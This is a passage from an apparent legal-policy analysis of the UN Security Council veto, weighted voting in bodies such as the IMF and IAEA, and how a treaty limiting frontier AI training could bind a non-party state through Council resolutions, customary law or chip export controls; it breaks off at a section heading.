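Each of the Security Council's fifteen members has one vote. A procedural decision, such as adding an item to the agenda, needs nine votes from any members. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. One permanent member can therefore defeat a draft that the other fourteen members support.

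A permanent member's vote against a draft resolution is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, a Russian draft on the war got four votes. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) calls the American vote against it a veto, but the draft was five short of the nine votes it needed. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports that a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz got eleven votes on 7 April and failed only because China and Russia opposed it.

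Taken literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes. But the Council reads the phrase to let a resolution pass when a permanent member abstains or is absent, and in 1971 the ICJ described the Council's practice on abstention as generally accepted. In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, James (2024) finds this reading far from obvious and notes that one writer in 1946 assumed the opposite. UN members thus narrowed the veto through practice, without amending the Charter.

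The UN Charter is hard to amend. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it. Article 109 lets two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members call a conference to review the Charter, but its proposals would need the same ratifications. Members have never held such a conference. In 1965, an amendment enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen without changing the permanent seats or the veto.

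### The bargain at San Francisco

Nearly every decision in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required unanimity, so any member could block action, as Japan did after invading Manchuria in 1931. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to keep a veto only for the permanent members of the new Security Council. With China, they then sponsored the San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter.

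Smaller states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality, but many of them would have accepted a limited one. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, conceded that the great powers might need a veto over sanctions and the use of force. He saw no good argument for letting one of them stop the Council from helping to settle a dispute peacefully, even when both parties wanted help. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to the Australian government, lists fourteen countries that strongly supported this view, including Canada, Brazil and Egypt. Evatt also complained that the great powers' control over amendments gave them a veto "in perpetuity".

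The smaller states sent the sponsors questions about the veto, and the sponsors replied in a joint statement on 7 June. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They accepted that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. But they insisted on a veto from the investigation stage onward, because an investigation might eventually lead to enforcement. They also claimed a veto over whether a question was procedural.

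The right to discuss disputes was a real concession, because the Soviet Union had wanted a veto over discussion too until Stalin gave way on 6 June. The sponsors conceded little else. The American senator Tom Connally told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his own copy. Australia's amendment to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions, as Evatt (1945) reported in *Evatt to Chifley*. The committee then approved the Yalta formula by thirty votes to two, with Colombia and Cuba voting against and fifteen states abstaining.

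Smaller states signed the UN Charter mainly to keep the great powers in the United Nations. South Africa said openly that it would support the veto formula, whatever the formula's merits, to keep the great powers united. Delegates from several Spanish-American countries later resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure.

### Three justifications

The veto is lawful because states consented to it. The UN had 51 original members, and another 142 have accepted the Charter since. States could stay out, as Switzerland did until 2002. Connally threatened that the United States would stay out, which it was free to do, so his threat was not the kind of coercion that makes a treaty void. States give this consent only once, which is its weakness. Countries that became independent after 1945 could take the Charter as it stood or stay outside, and those that joined cannot remove the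 veto without the agreement of the states that hold it.

The argument from responsibility starts with Article 24, in which members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security. The drafters expected the permanent members to supply most of the troops, and their chiefs of staff to advise the Council on using them. Evatt accepted a veto "in a shooting-match" for that reason. But UN members never made the agreements that would have given the Council its own forces. Most UN peacekeepers now come from countries without permanent seats, such as Nepal, Bangladesh and Rwanda, although the five permanent members pay a higher rate towards the cost. Military responsibility also cannot explain a veto over who may join the UN. The Soviet Union used 37 of its 96 Cold War vetoes to block membership applications, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent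 group that monitors the Council.

The need to keep great powers in the United Nations is a political reason for the veto, and it applies only to states whose absence would wreck the organisation. James argues that in 1945 these were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France had signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, and China owed its seat largely to American support. James also thinks the United States might have managed without a veto, because it could expect a friendly majority on the Council. President Truman, however, believed that the Senate would have rejected a Charter without one.

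Not all of these justifications hold when a permanent member is itself the aggressor. In December 1989, the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama. In February 2022, Russia vetoed one on its invasion of Ukraine. Such vetoes are still legally valid because states consented to the Charter, which has no exception for aggressors. Responsibility for peace cannot justify them, because the state casting the veto is the one breaking the peace. The need to keep great powers in the United Nations is still a reason not to order military action against a nuclear-armed state, since that could start a far larger war. It is a much weaker reason to let that state block a condemnation or an investigation.

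A veto also does not make an invasion lawful. Other states may still help the victim defend itself, and the Council can refer the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote. It did so over Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia could not veto the referral. The Assembly then deplored Russia's aggression, but it could not order Russia to withdraw.

### Proposed legal limits

The clearest limit on the veto is already in Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. Council members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar cited by Security Council Report found that they broke it sixteen times between 1952 and 1990. The last state to abstain expressly under the rule was Argentina in 1960, after Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

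The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain has probably survived decades of disuse. Permanent members could argue that it has lapsed, much as practice changed the meaning of "concurring votes" so that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. But hardly anyone still contests that change, whereas governments continue to demand compulsory abstention. One called in the Assembly for its "long-overdue implementation", according to a United Nations record. The duty does not cover votes on sanctions or force, however, so an aggressor could obey it and still veto any measure that would compel it to stop.

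Another proposal relies on good faith, which Article 2(2) requires of members in carrying out their Charter obligations. Under this proposal, a state abuses the veto by using it only to protect its own crimes. The ICJ gave the idea some support in 1948, when it advised that states voting on a membership application may not add conditions to those in the Charter. But in 1950 it advised that the Assembly cannot admit a state without the Council's recommendation, even if a veto is the only obstacle. An improper veto may therefore still block a decision.

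Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations calls the veto an "inalienable right" whose use is "in no way a violation". It would also be hard to judge whether a state had cast a veto in good faith. In the General Assembly debate on the Hormuz draft, China and Russia said that the resolution could have lent legitimacy to further attacks on Iran, while the Gulf states behind it said that they were responding to a threat to world shipping (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). A court would have to decide whether China and Russia were sincere, as well as whether they were right.

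The American law professor Jennifer Trahan, whom James cites, argues partly from peremptory norms that a permanent member may not veto action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. She suggests asking the ICJ for an opinion. But a ban on committing genocide does not plainly require a state to vote for a particular resolution about it. The separate treaty duty to prevent genocide is a better basis, because a permanent member has unusual power to help, but the member could usually claim that a different measure would work better.

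### Debate without reform

Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The vetoing state goes first on the list of speakers but does not have to explain its vote, and the Assembly cannot override the veto. Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored the rule two months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

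The rule has not stopped vetoes. In autumn 2026 the Assembly debated a Chinese and Russian veto over a panel of experts on Iran sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara, arguing that it prejudged the territory's future. Gaston (2026) explains in *Beyond the Veto* that this ended the mission after 35 years, because its mandate had to be renewed. One state could therefore use its veto to close an existing body as well as to prevent a new one.

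Reform talks have produced no agreed text. At the General Assembly's 2025 debate on the veto, Malaysia called it contrary to sovereign equality and proposed that blocking a decision require two permanent members, three elected members and a majority of the Assembly. The United States opposed any alteration or expansion of the veto, and Russia opposed any limits on it (United Nations, *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*, 2025).

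In October 2026 India complained that a group led by Italy, and including Pakistan, was using demands for consensus as a "disguised, de facto veto" over talks on Security Council reform (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). India wants a permanent seat, and it said new permanent members without a veto would be second-class (Press Trust of India, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*, 2026). Its complaint is therefore partly about who holds the veto, and giving vetoes to more states would make the Council easier to block.

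### Votes for money and seats for expertise

The IMF ties votes to contributions. Each member gets the same number of basic votes, plus more according to its quota, which largely reflects the size of its economy and determines how much it pays in. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes. Since the most important decisions need 85 per cent, it can block them alone, and no other country can. No clause names the United States as a privileged member, but it can use this veto to block a change in quotas that would take the veto away.

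The IAEA reserves some seats for technically advanced states. Each year its outgoing 35-member Board of Governors designates the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced state in each region that those ten do not represent. The agency's full membership elects the rest. (The chemical weapons body similarly reserves some seats for countries with large chemical industries.) Each governor has one vote, and nobody has a veto. The designated states can change, as in 1977, when the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt. Incumbents still have considerable influence, because they decide which states count as advanced.

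These systems are easier to defend than the Council's because they tie a state's extra say to something other states can also acquire. In practice, a poor country cannot easily build a large economy or a nuclear industry, but neither treaty limits the upper tier to named states or to those that qualified by a set date.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. States that broke the rules would face punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

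Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on Baruch's plan. The plan then stalled in the Security Council.

Baruch's rule on punishment was formally equal, because all five permanent members would have lost their veto over it. But the Soviet Union would have lost far more in practice, because only the United States could count on most of the Council's votes. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The plan's failure suggests that a great power may refuse an equal voting rule if it expects to be in the minority.

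### Reserved seats on an AI body

These precedents would support an AI treaty that reserved council seats for the United States and China, provided that the other parties agreed. The need to keep both countries in the treaty would be a strong argument for reserving the seats, since a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without them. That argument would be harder to make for all nine of Forethought's founding members, because a treaty could probably survive without one of the smaller ones.

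The IAEA's method would suit Marenia better than a fixed list. The treaty could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power, measured every few years by a published method, and give each member one vote. If the United States and China insisted on vetoes, Marenia could try to confine them to decisions on the use of force, as Evatt wanted. It should also insist that no state vote on an inspection of its own territory. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let each country block inspections of its own territory, although the Charter forbids even a permanent member to vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute. The inspectorate would also need a permanent mandate, because otherwise a single veto could end it at renewal.

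Unequal votes are easier to defend than unequal permissions because they can leave every state under the same substantive rules. The Charter forbids both France and Fiji from committing aggression, even though France can veto the Council's response. A licensed-developer treaty would make the same training run lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The need for some body to make decisions for a large membership is a reason for unequal votes, but letting only certain countries build frontier models needs a separate reason, such as evidence that they would do it more safely. Elected Council members also keep some influence, since any seven of them can block a resolution by withholding their votes. Marenia's promise not to train frontier models would give it no comparable power over the states allowed to train them.

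The distinction between unequal votes and unequal permissions weakens if the states with more voting power decide who gets permission. If the United States and Marenia were under the same cap on training runs, but the United States could veto Marenia's runs and Marenia had no say over American ones, the United States would soon be permitted to do more than Marenia.

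## Can states that never agreed be bound?

If a UN member refuses every version of an AI treaty, other states cannot bind it just by agreeing among themselves. The UN Security Council probably can, because the state accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN. Lawyers have also argued that a treaty's rules can bind outsiders through customary law, through the UN Charter's clause on non-members, or because some treaties apply to every state, but these arguments are much weaker.

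### Treaties and outsiders

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outsider without its consent. Article 35 sets a stricter test for obligations, which arise only if the parties intend the clause to bind the outsider and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which would declare itself bound by the principles of their proposed agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the NPT without being a party.

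A treaty can more easily give outsiders rights, because Article 36 presumes that an outsider assents to a benefit unless it indicates otherwise. However, an outsider that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. A licensed-developer treaty could therefore offer outsiders access to the licensed models on the condition that they train nothing above the threshold. Marenia would have to meet that condition while it used the models, but it could decline the offer and stay free to train above the threshold.

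### Custom and objection

Under Article 38 of the Convention, a treaty rule can become binding on non-parties as customary law. Denmark and the Netherlands argued before the ICJ that a method for dividing the continental shelf, set out in a 1958 treaty, bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 1969 the Court rejected this argument and set demanding conditions for a treaty rule to become custom. The rule must be capable of serving as general law, and state practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects.

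A ban on training runs above a certain size could perhaps become customary law if the leading developers and chip-making states all observed it because they thought the law required it. A clause licensing named states almost certainly could not, since it is an exception for particular countries rather than a general rule. Custom would also be poorly suited to a threshold that a treaty body can change at short notice.

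Marenia could avoid being bound by objecting while the custom was forming. In a 1951 fisheries case between Britain and Norway, the ICJ found that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing lines across bays was not general law. It added that the limit would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom require an objector to state its position clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. An objection does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, but no peremptory norm restricts AI training.

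### Antarctica and "objective regimes"

Some lawyers argue that certain treaties, usually about territory, create an "objective regime" that every state must respect. The best precedent is an arms-control commitment that Russia made to Britain and France in 1856, when it promised not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. After Finland became independent and took over the islands, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations in 1920 that the restriction still applied. The committee said that Finland had to observe it as the islands' new possessor, and that Sweden could insist on it even though it had not been a party.

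In the more ambitious 1959 Antarctic Treaty, twelve states agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. They also promised to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody else broke these rules. Any UN member can join, but only "consultative parties" make decisions and appoint inspectors. The original twelve have that status permanently, while a later member has it only as long as it carries out substantial research there, for example by running a scientific station, which few poor countries can afford.

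Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, attacked this arrangement at the UN in 1982, arguing that Antarctica belonged to the whole international community. The following year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda. They objected to a small group making decisions for a continent it did not own, particularly while the group was discussing rules for mining. Many developing countries also objected to the membership of apartheid South Africa. The consultative parties replied that the treaty was open and had kept the peace. They later refused to participate in most of the Assembly's votes on Antarctica, but they also granted consultative status to more states, and 29 held it by 2014. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, without consultative status.

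Malaysia's campaign makes it hard to argue that outsiders had silently accepted the consultative parties' authority. But hardly anyone opposed the ban on military activity, and there is a fair case that it has become customary law. In the 1960s the International Law Commission considered an article on objective regimes for the Vienna Convention and left it out, partly because custom could bind non-parties without it.

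An AI treaty would be a poor candidate for an objective regime in any case, because its parties would have no claim to Marenia's data centres. The Åland restriction, by contrast, came from the state that then held the islands, and seven of the Antarctic Treaty's original parties claimed parts of the continent.

### The Charter's clause on non-members

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. Kelsen thought this imposed duties on states that had never joined. The clause reads more naturally as imposing a duty on the UN itself. The disagreement matters little today because almost every state is a member. The principles, such as peaceful settlement and the ban on force, also do not limit the development of a technology.

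### How a Council decision binds

The Security Council could order Marenia to stop training large models under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. It would take four legal steps:

1. *A finding.* Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It does not have to find that anyone has broken the law. In January 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat to peace.
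2. *Measures.* Article 41 lets the Council decide on measures short of armed force. These "may include" cutting trade and communications, so the list is not complete.
3. *A duty to comply.* Under Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Recommendations do not bind them. The ICJ advised in 1971 that the wording of a resolution, the debates behind it and the Charter articles it invokes show which it is.
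4. *Priority.* Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. The Vienna Convention's own rules on conflicting treaties give way to this article.

Libya tested the last step after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. Libya asked the ICJ for protection, arguing that a 1971 aviation treaty let it prosecute them at home. Three days after the hearings ended in March 1992, the Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands. The Court then refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5, holding that, on a preliminary view, the duty to obey the Council prevailed over the treaty.

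If the Netherlands had promised by treaty to supply Marenia with chip-making machines and the Council banned the sale, the Netherlands would have to stop. Marenia could not avoid the order by calling AI a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter protects domestic affairs from UN intervention but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

### Iraq and North Korea

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Council adopted resolution 687 by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, to renounce nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. Iraq had already promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, but no treaty limited its missiles, and its neighbours remained free to keep theirs.

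Iraq formally accepted the terms, because the resolution made this a condition of the ceasefire. It was also bound to disarm as a UN member, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII. The case is still a narrow precedent for AI, because Iraq had invaded another country and used chemical weapons, whereas Marenia would only have owned chips and declined a treaty.

The Council can act without an invasion, as it did against North Korea. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and stop launching ballistic missiles. This duty comes from the Charter, so it applies whether or not the withdrawal was valid. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that leaves the agreement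 they propose. North Korea has never complied, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions.

### Iran and the "snapback"

In December 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran considers part of its right to peaceful nuclear energy under the NPT. Because of Article 103, the order was lawful even if Iran was right about the NPT. Brazil and Turkey, then elected members of the Council, voted against another round of sanctions in 2010, but the resolution still bound them. Brazil implemented it two months later while stating its disagreement.

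Iran accepted limits on its programme in a 2015 deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In resolution 2231 the Council endorsed the deal and lifted its earlier sanctions, but included a "snapback" procedure to restore them. Any participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto", because any permanent member could block that vote.

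On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany gave notice to trigger the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. Nobody needed to use a veto, because a South Korean draft to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed, according to Associated Press' *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions by six months also got four votes, with nine against, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (2025).

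Western governments hold that UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September. Russia, China and Iran reply that the European notice was invalid and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, ending the sanctions permanently. Their best argument is that the Europeans did not complete the dispute process in the 2015 deal, which required a complaint to go through a joint commission and then foreign ministers or an advisory board before it reached the Council. The Europeans started this process in 2020, but Sedehi finds that the commission never met and the later steps never happened. The three European states had themselves faulted Iran for skipping the same process when it reduced its compliance.

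Russia, China and Iran also argued that the Europeans could not enforce a deal they had failed to honour, since they had not delivered the promised trade and finance after the United States left it in 2018. The ICJ has generally been reluctant to accept such arguments. The resolution's operative text better supports the European position, because it starts the thirty days from a participant's notice. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the procedural objection is serious, and no court has ruled on it.

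The dispute has made the sanctions much harder to apply. The Council's sanctions committee works by consensus, so Russia or China can block it from listing a company or even agreeing on an agenda. The Council never appointed the experts who were supposed to monitor compliance. In September 2026 eleven members voted to renew the experts' mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). By October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). A similar split over AI sanctions would leave Marenia's trading partners to decide for themselves whether the sanctions existed.

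### Rules for every state

In April 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII, ordering every state to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass laws against such efforts, secure dangerous materials and control exports. The resolution names no offending state and has no end date, so it looks much more like legislation than a sanction.

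Its supporters argued that treaties covered governments but left a gap for terrorists and smugglers. Negotiating a new treaty would have taken years, and the states of most concern might not have joined. The Charter's wording also supports their case, because Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one country and Article 41 gives only examples of possible measures.

Opponents replied that the UN's founders gave the Council power to deal with particular crises rather than to write general law, and that fifteen governments should not legislate for the rest. Pakistan, then an elected member, added that the Council could never enforce the nuclear powers' disarmament duties, because those powers hold vetoes. India, which has never joined the NPT, warned that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed.

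The critics' best textual argument is Article 26 of the Charter, which makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans "to be submitted to the Members" for regulating armaments. If the Council could impose a permanent system of arms limits under Chapter VII, it would hardly need to submit a plan. A defender can answer that Article 26 covers ordinary peacetime planning and leaves the Council's emergency powers intact.

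The objections influenced the text of resolution 1540, which provides that nothing in it alters the parties' rights and duties under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Pakistan voted for the final version. States have since reported to the Council on how they apply the resolution, which suggests that most accept the Council's authority to require controls on private actors. That acceptance is weaker support for a permanent order that most governments give up a technology while a few keep it.

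An AI resolution modelled on resolution 1540 would require each state to stop private developers, American as well as Marenian, from training AI models above a set limit. But resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. If the drafters copied that definition, any government could license its own frontier project, and the resolution would do little to keep the number of frontier AI developers small.

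### Who can hold the Council to the law?

Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, and sovereign equality is the first principle the Charter lists. Marenia could argue that an order reserving frontier AI for a few states breaches this principle. The argument would probably fail on the formal reading of equality, because the Council has often imposed duties on one state and not others. Marenia would do better to argue that the Council had no evidence of a threat, or that its measures went far beyond what the threat required.

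The most important ruling on the Security Council's legal limits is the 1995 Tadić decision by the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal, a criminal court that the Council had created. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against prisoners and civilians, argued that the Council had no power to set up the tribunal. The chamber decided that it could examine the question because its own jurisdiction depended on the answer. It held that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law", but that the Council has wide discretion both in finding a threat and in choosing measures. It concluded that the tribunal was a lawful measure under Article 41 and rejected Tadić's challenge.

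Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success in the European Union's courts. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freezing regulation as it applied to him in 2008, because he had had no chance to see or answer the evidence. The judges reviewed only the European measure, and left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. They accepted that their ruling did not challenge the Security Council resolution's priority in international law. EU governments could therefore have a duty under a Security Council resolution that EU courts would not let them carry out.

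A Marenian AI company could use the reasoning in *Kadi* if European governments froze its assets without a hearing. Marenia's government would find it harder to challenge a resolution directed at the country. The ICJ has said it has no general power to review Council decisions, though it may have to consider their validity when deciding a case. It found in 1998 that it could hear Libya's claims over Lockerbie, but the parties dropped the cases in 2003, before the Court ruled on whether the Council's orders were valid. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which would carry weight but not bind the Council.

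States can also jointly refuse to comply. In June 1998 African governments announced that they would stop applying the air embargo on Libya unless Britain and the United States agreed to try the suspects in a neutral country. That August the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands. Open refusal worked as pressure, but a state that defies a valid order breaks the Charter, and no court can tell it in advance whether the order is valid.

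### What the AI drafts say about outsiders

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, only parties may own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties "are denied such access". The parties may spy on suspicious activity in non-party countries, and the Executive Council may ask those countries for information. Unauthorised training above the agreement's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that withdraws must first give up its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

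These clauses can bind the parties to stop selling chips to Marenia. They cannot make it unlawful for Marenia to keep the 20,000 H100s it already has, or require it to admit inspectors. The presumption about superintelligence would also have no legal effect on Marenia. Under another clause, parties agree not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, which can waive their own complaints but not Marenia's right to complain if someone bombs its data centres. A party that later withdrew would be in a weaker position than Marenia, because by joining it had accepted the duty to surrender its chips.

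Except in emergencies, the draft also directs parties to try other measures, including an appeal to the Security Council, before taking Protective Actions. Of the non-military steps it lists, only a Council decision could give Marenia a new legal duty to stop.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the Security Council votes on a resolution that orders every state outside a named list to stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Marenia has no seat on the Council. The resolution needs nine votes, so if all five permanent members vote in favour, it passes with the support of four of the ten elected members. It then binds Marenia, even if the other six elected members and most of the General Assembly oppose it. If Marenia held an elected seat, it could vote against the resolution but would still be bound if it passed.

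If China vetoes the resolution instead, neither China nor Marenia has any new duty. If China abstains, the resolution would pass with nine other votes and bind China as well, because Article 25 makes no exception for permanent members. The Council can therefore bind a permanent member, but only if that member chooses not to veto the resolution.

This affects who would be on the list. Britain, France and Russia would have little reason to accept a resolution that reserved frontier AI for the United States and China, and any of them could veto it. Each would probably want a licence in return for its vote, whatever the state of its AI industry. An equal cap could pass without such a list, but if the United States later broke the cap, the Council could not impose sanctions without American agreement.

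Once the AI order was in force, any permanent member could also veto a resolution to lift it. The Council did not lift resolution 687's weapons restrictions until December 2010, more than seven years after the government they targeted had fallen. If the AI order had no end date, a single permanent member could keep Marenia under it indefinitely. Marenia should therefore ask its friends on the Council for an expiry date that takes effect without a vote.

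## Are supplier groups and export controls lawful?

A Security Council order against Marenia would need nine votes and no veto. The countries that make AI chips and chip-making machines could achieve much the same effect without a vote by refusing to sell. Refusing is usually lawful because international law imposes no general duty to trade. Some treaties restrict such refusals, and the most important of these for chips are the world trade agreements. They give Marenia a serious claim, but the United States could prevent a final ruling on it.

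### Four groups without a treaty

Supplier governments already coordinate their export controls on weapons technology through four informal groups, each with between 35 and 48 members.

| Group | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Founded after India's 1974 nuclear test | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
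| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, replacing a Western Cold War body | Conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses |

Each group adopts guidelines and a list of controlled goods by consensus, so any member can block a change. Members then write the list into their own export laws. A company that wants to export a listed item must apply to its own government for a licence. Some guidelines are stricter than others. Members of the missile group should almost always refuse to export a complete missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, while the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each decision to the exporting state.

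No treaty set up any of these groups. A member that ignores a guideline therefore breaks a political promise without breaking the law, and Marenia has no legal duty to follow guidelines it never accepted. The members' restraint is also weak evidence of customary law, since they describe their commitments as political. But members are still bound by their treaties. If Japan refuses a licence because a group's guidelines recommend it, the refusal is still Japan's own act, and Japan is responsible for any treaty it breaks by refusing. The Security Council can also make a group's list binding, as it did in 2006 when it used the nuclear and missile lists in its sanctions on North Korea.

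These groups are poorly suited to AI controls because they decide by consensus. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and could block a new entry on AI chips. The United States adopted its October 2022 controls on chip exports to China outside the Arrangement.

### The exemption for India

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members would sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear state only if IAEA safeguards covered all of that state's nuclear activities. India could not qualify, because it had a weapons programme and had never joined the NPT. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the rule. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections.

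The group broke no law by departing from its own guideline. The NPT was a more serious obstacle, but Article III requires safeguards only on the exported items, and India accepted those. Critics had a better argument under Article I, which bans helping non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons. India counts as a non-nuclear state under the treaty, and imported fuel for its power stations would leave more of its own uranium for bombs. The suppliers could reply that none of the imported fuel would go into a weapon, though this does not fully answer the objection about India's own uranium.

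India thus gained access to nuclear trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get. Those countries could complain, but the guidelines gave them no right to equal treatment. An informal group of chip suppliers could make a similar exception for a favoured country and refuse one to Marenia.

### No general duty to trade

The suppliers' basic defence is paragraph 276 of the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment, where the Court held that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to.

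The United States lost on that exception. The Court found that the 1985 US trade embargo violated the treaty of friendship and commerce that the United States had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. Marenia's lawyers should therefore first look for a promise that covers the goods, such as one in a friendship treaty or a supply agreement.

### Promises to share technology

Developing countries have long argued that Article IV of the NPT contains such a promise, and Iran and others believe many supplier controls breach it. The suppliers answer that the article covers only the "fullest possible exchange", which leaves them to judge what is possible, and that selling to a country they suspect of seeking a bomb would undermine the rest of the treaty. On the wording, the suppliers are right that Article IV does not entitle any country to a particular reactor, but a permanent refusal to sell anything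 to a party in good standing would be much harder to defend.

Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because it bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals, "including those in any international agreements". That phrase seems aimed at the Australia Group. In 1992 the group's members promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the Convention, but they have kept most of the controls. Their best defence is Article I, which forbids helping anyone "in any way" to acquire chemical weapons. That duty makes it reasonable to check buyers, but it doesn't justify refusing a compliant buyer without evidence of risk.

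China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The Assembly urged members not to keep restrictions incompatible with their existing obligations. It adopted another resolution on the subject in 2022. These resolutions are not binding, and the appeal to existing obligations creates no new ones. The 53 votes against the first resolution, including those of most Western suppliers, also make it hard to argue that a right to technology has become customary law.

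Neither treaty clause covers general-purpose chips. If Marenia wants a better promise in an AI treaty, it should ask for a deadline for each licence decision and a list of permitted reasons for refusal.

### Can a refusal be unlawful intervention?

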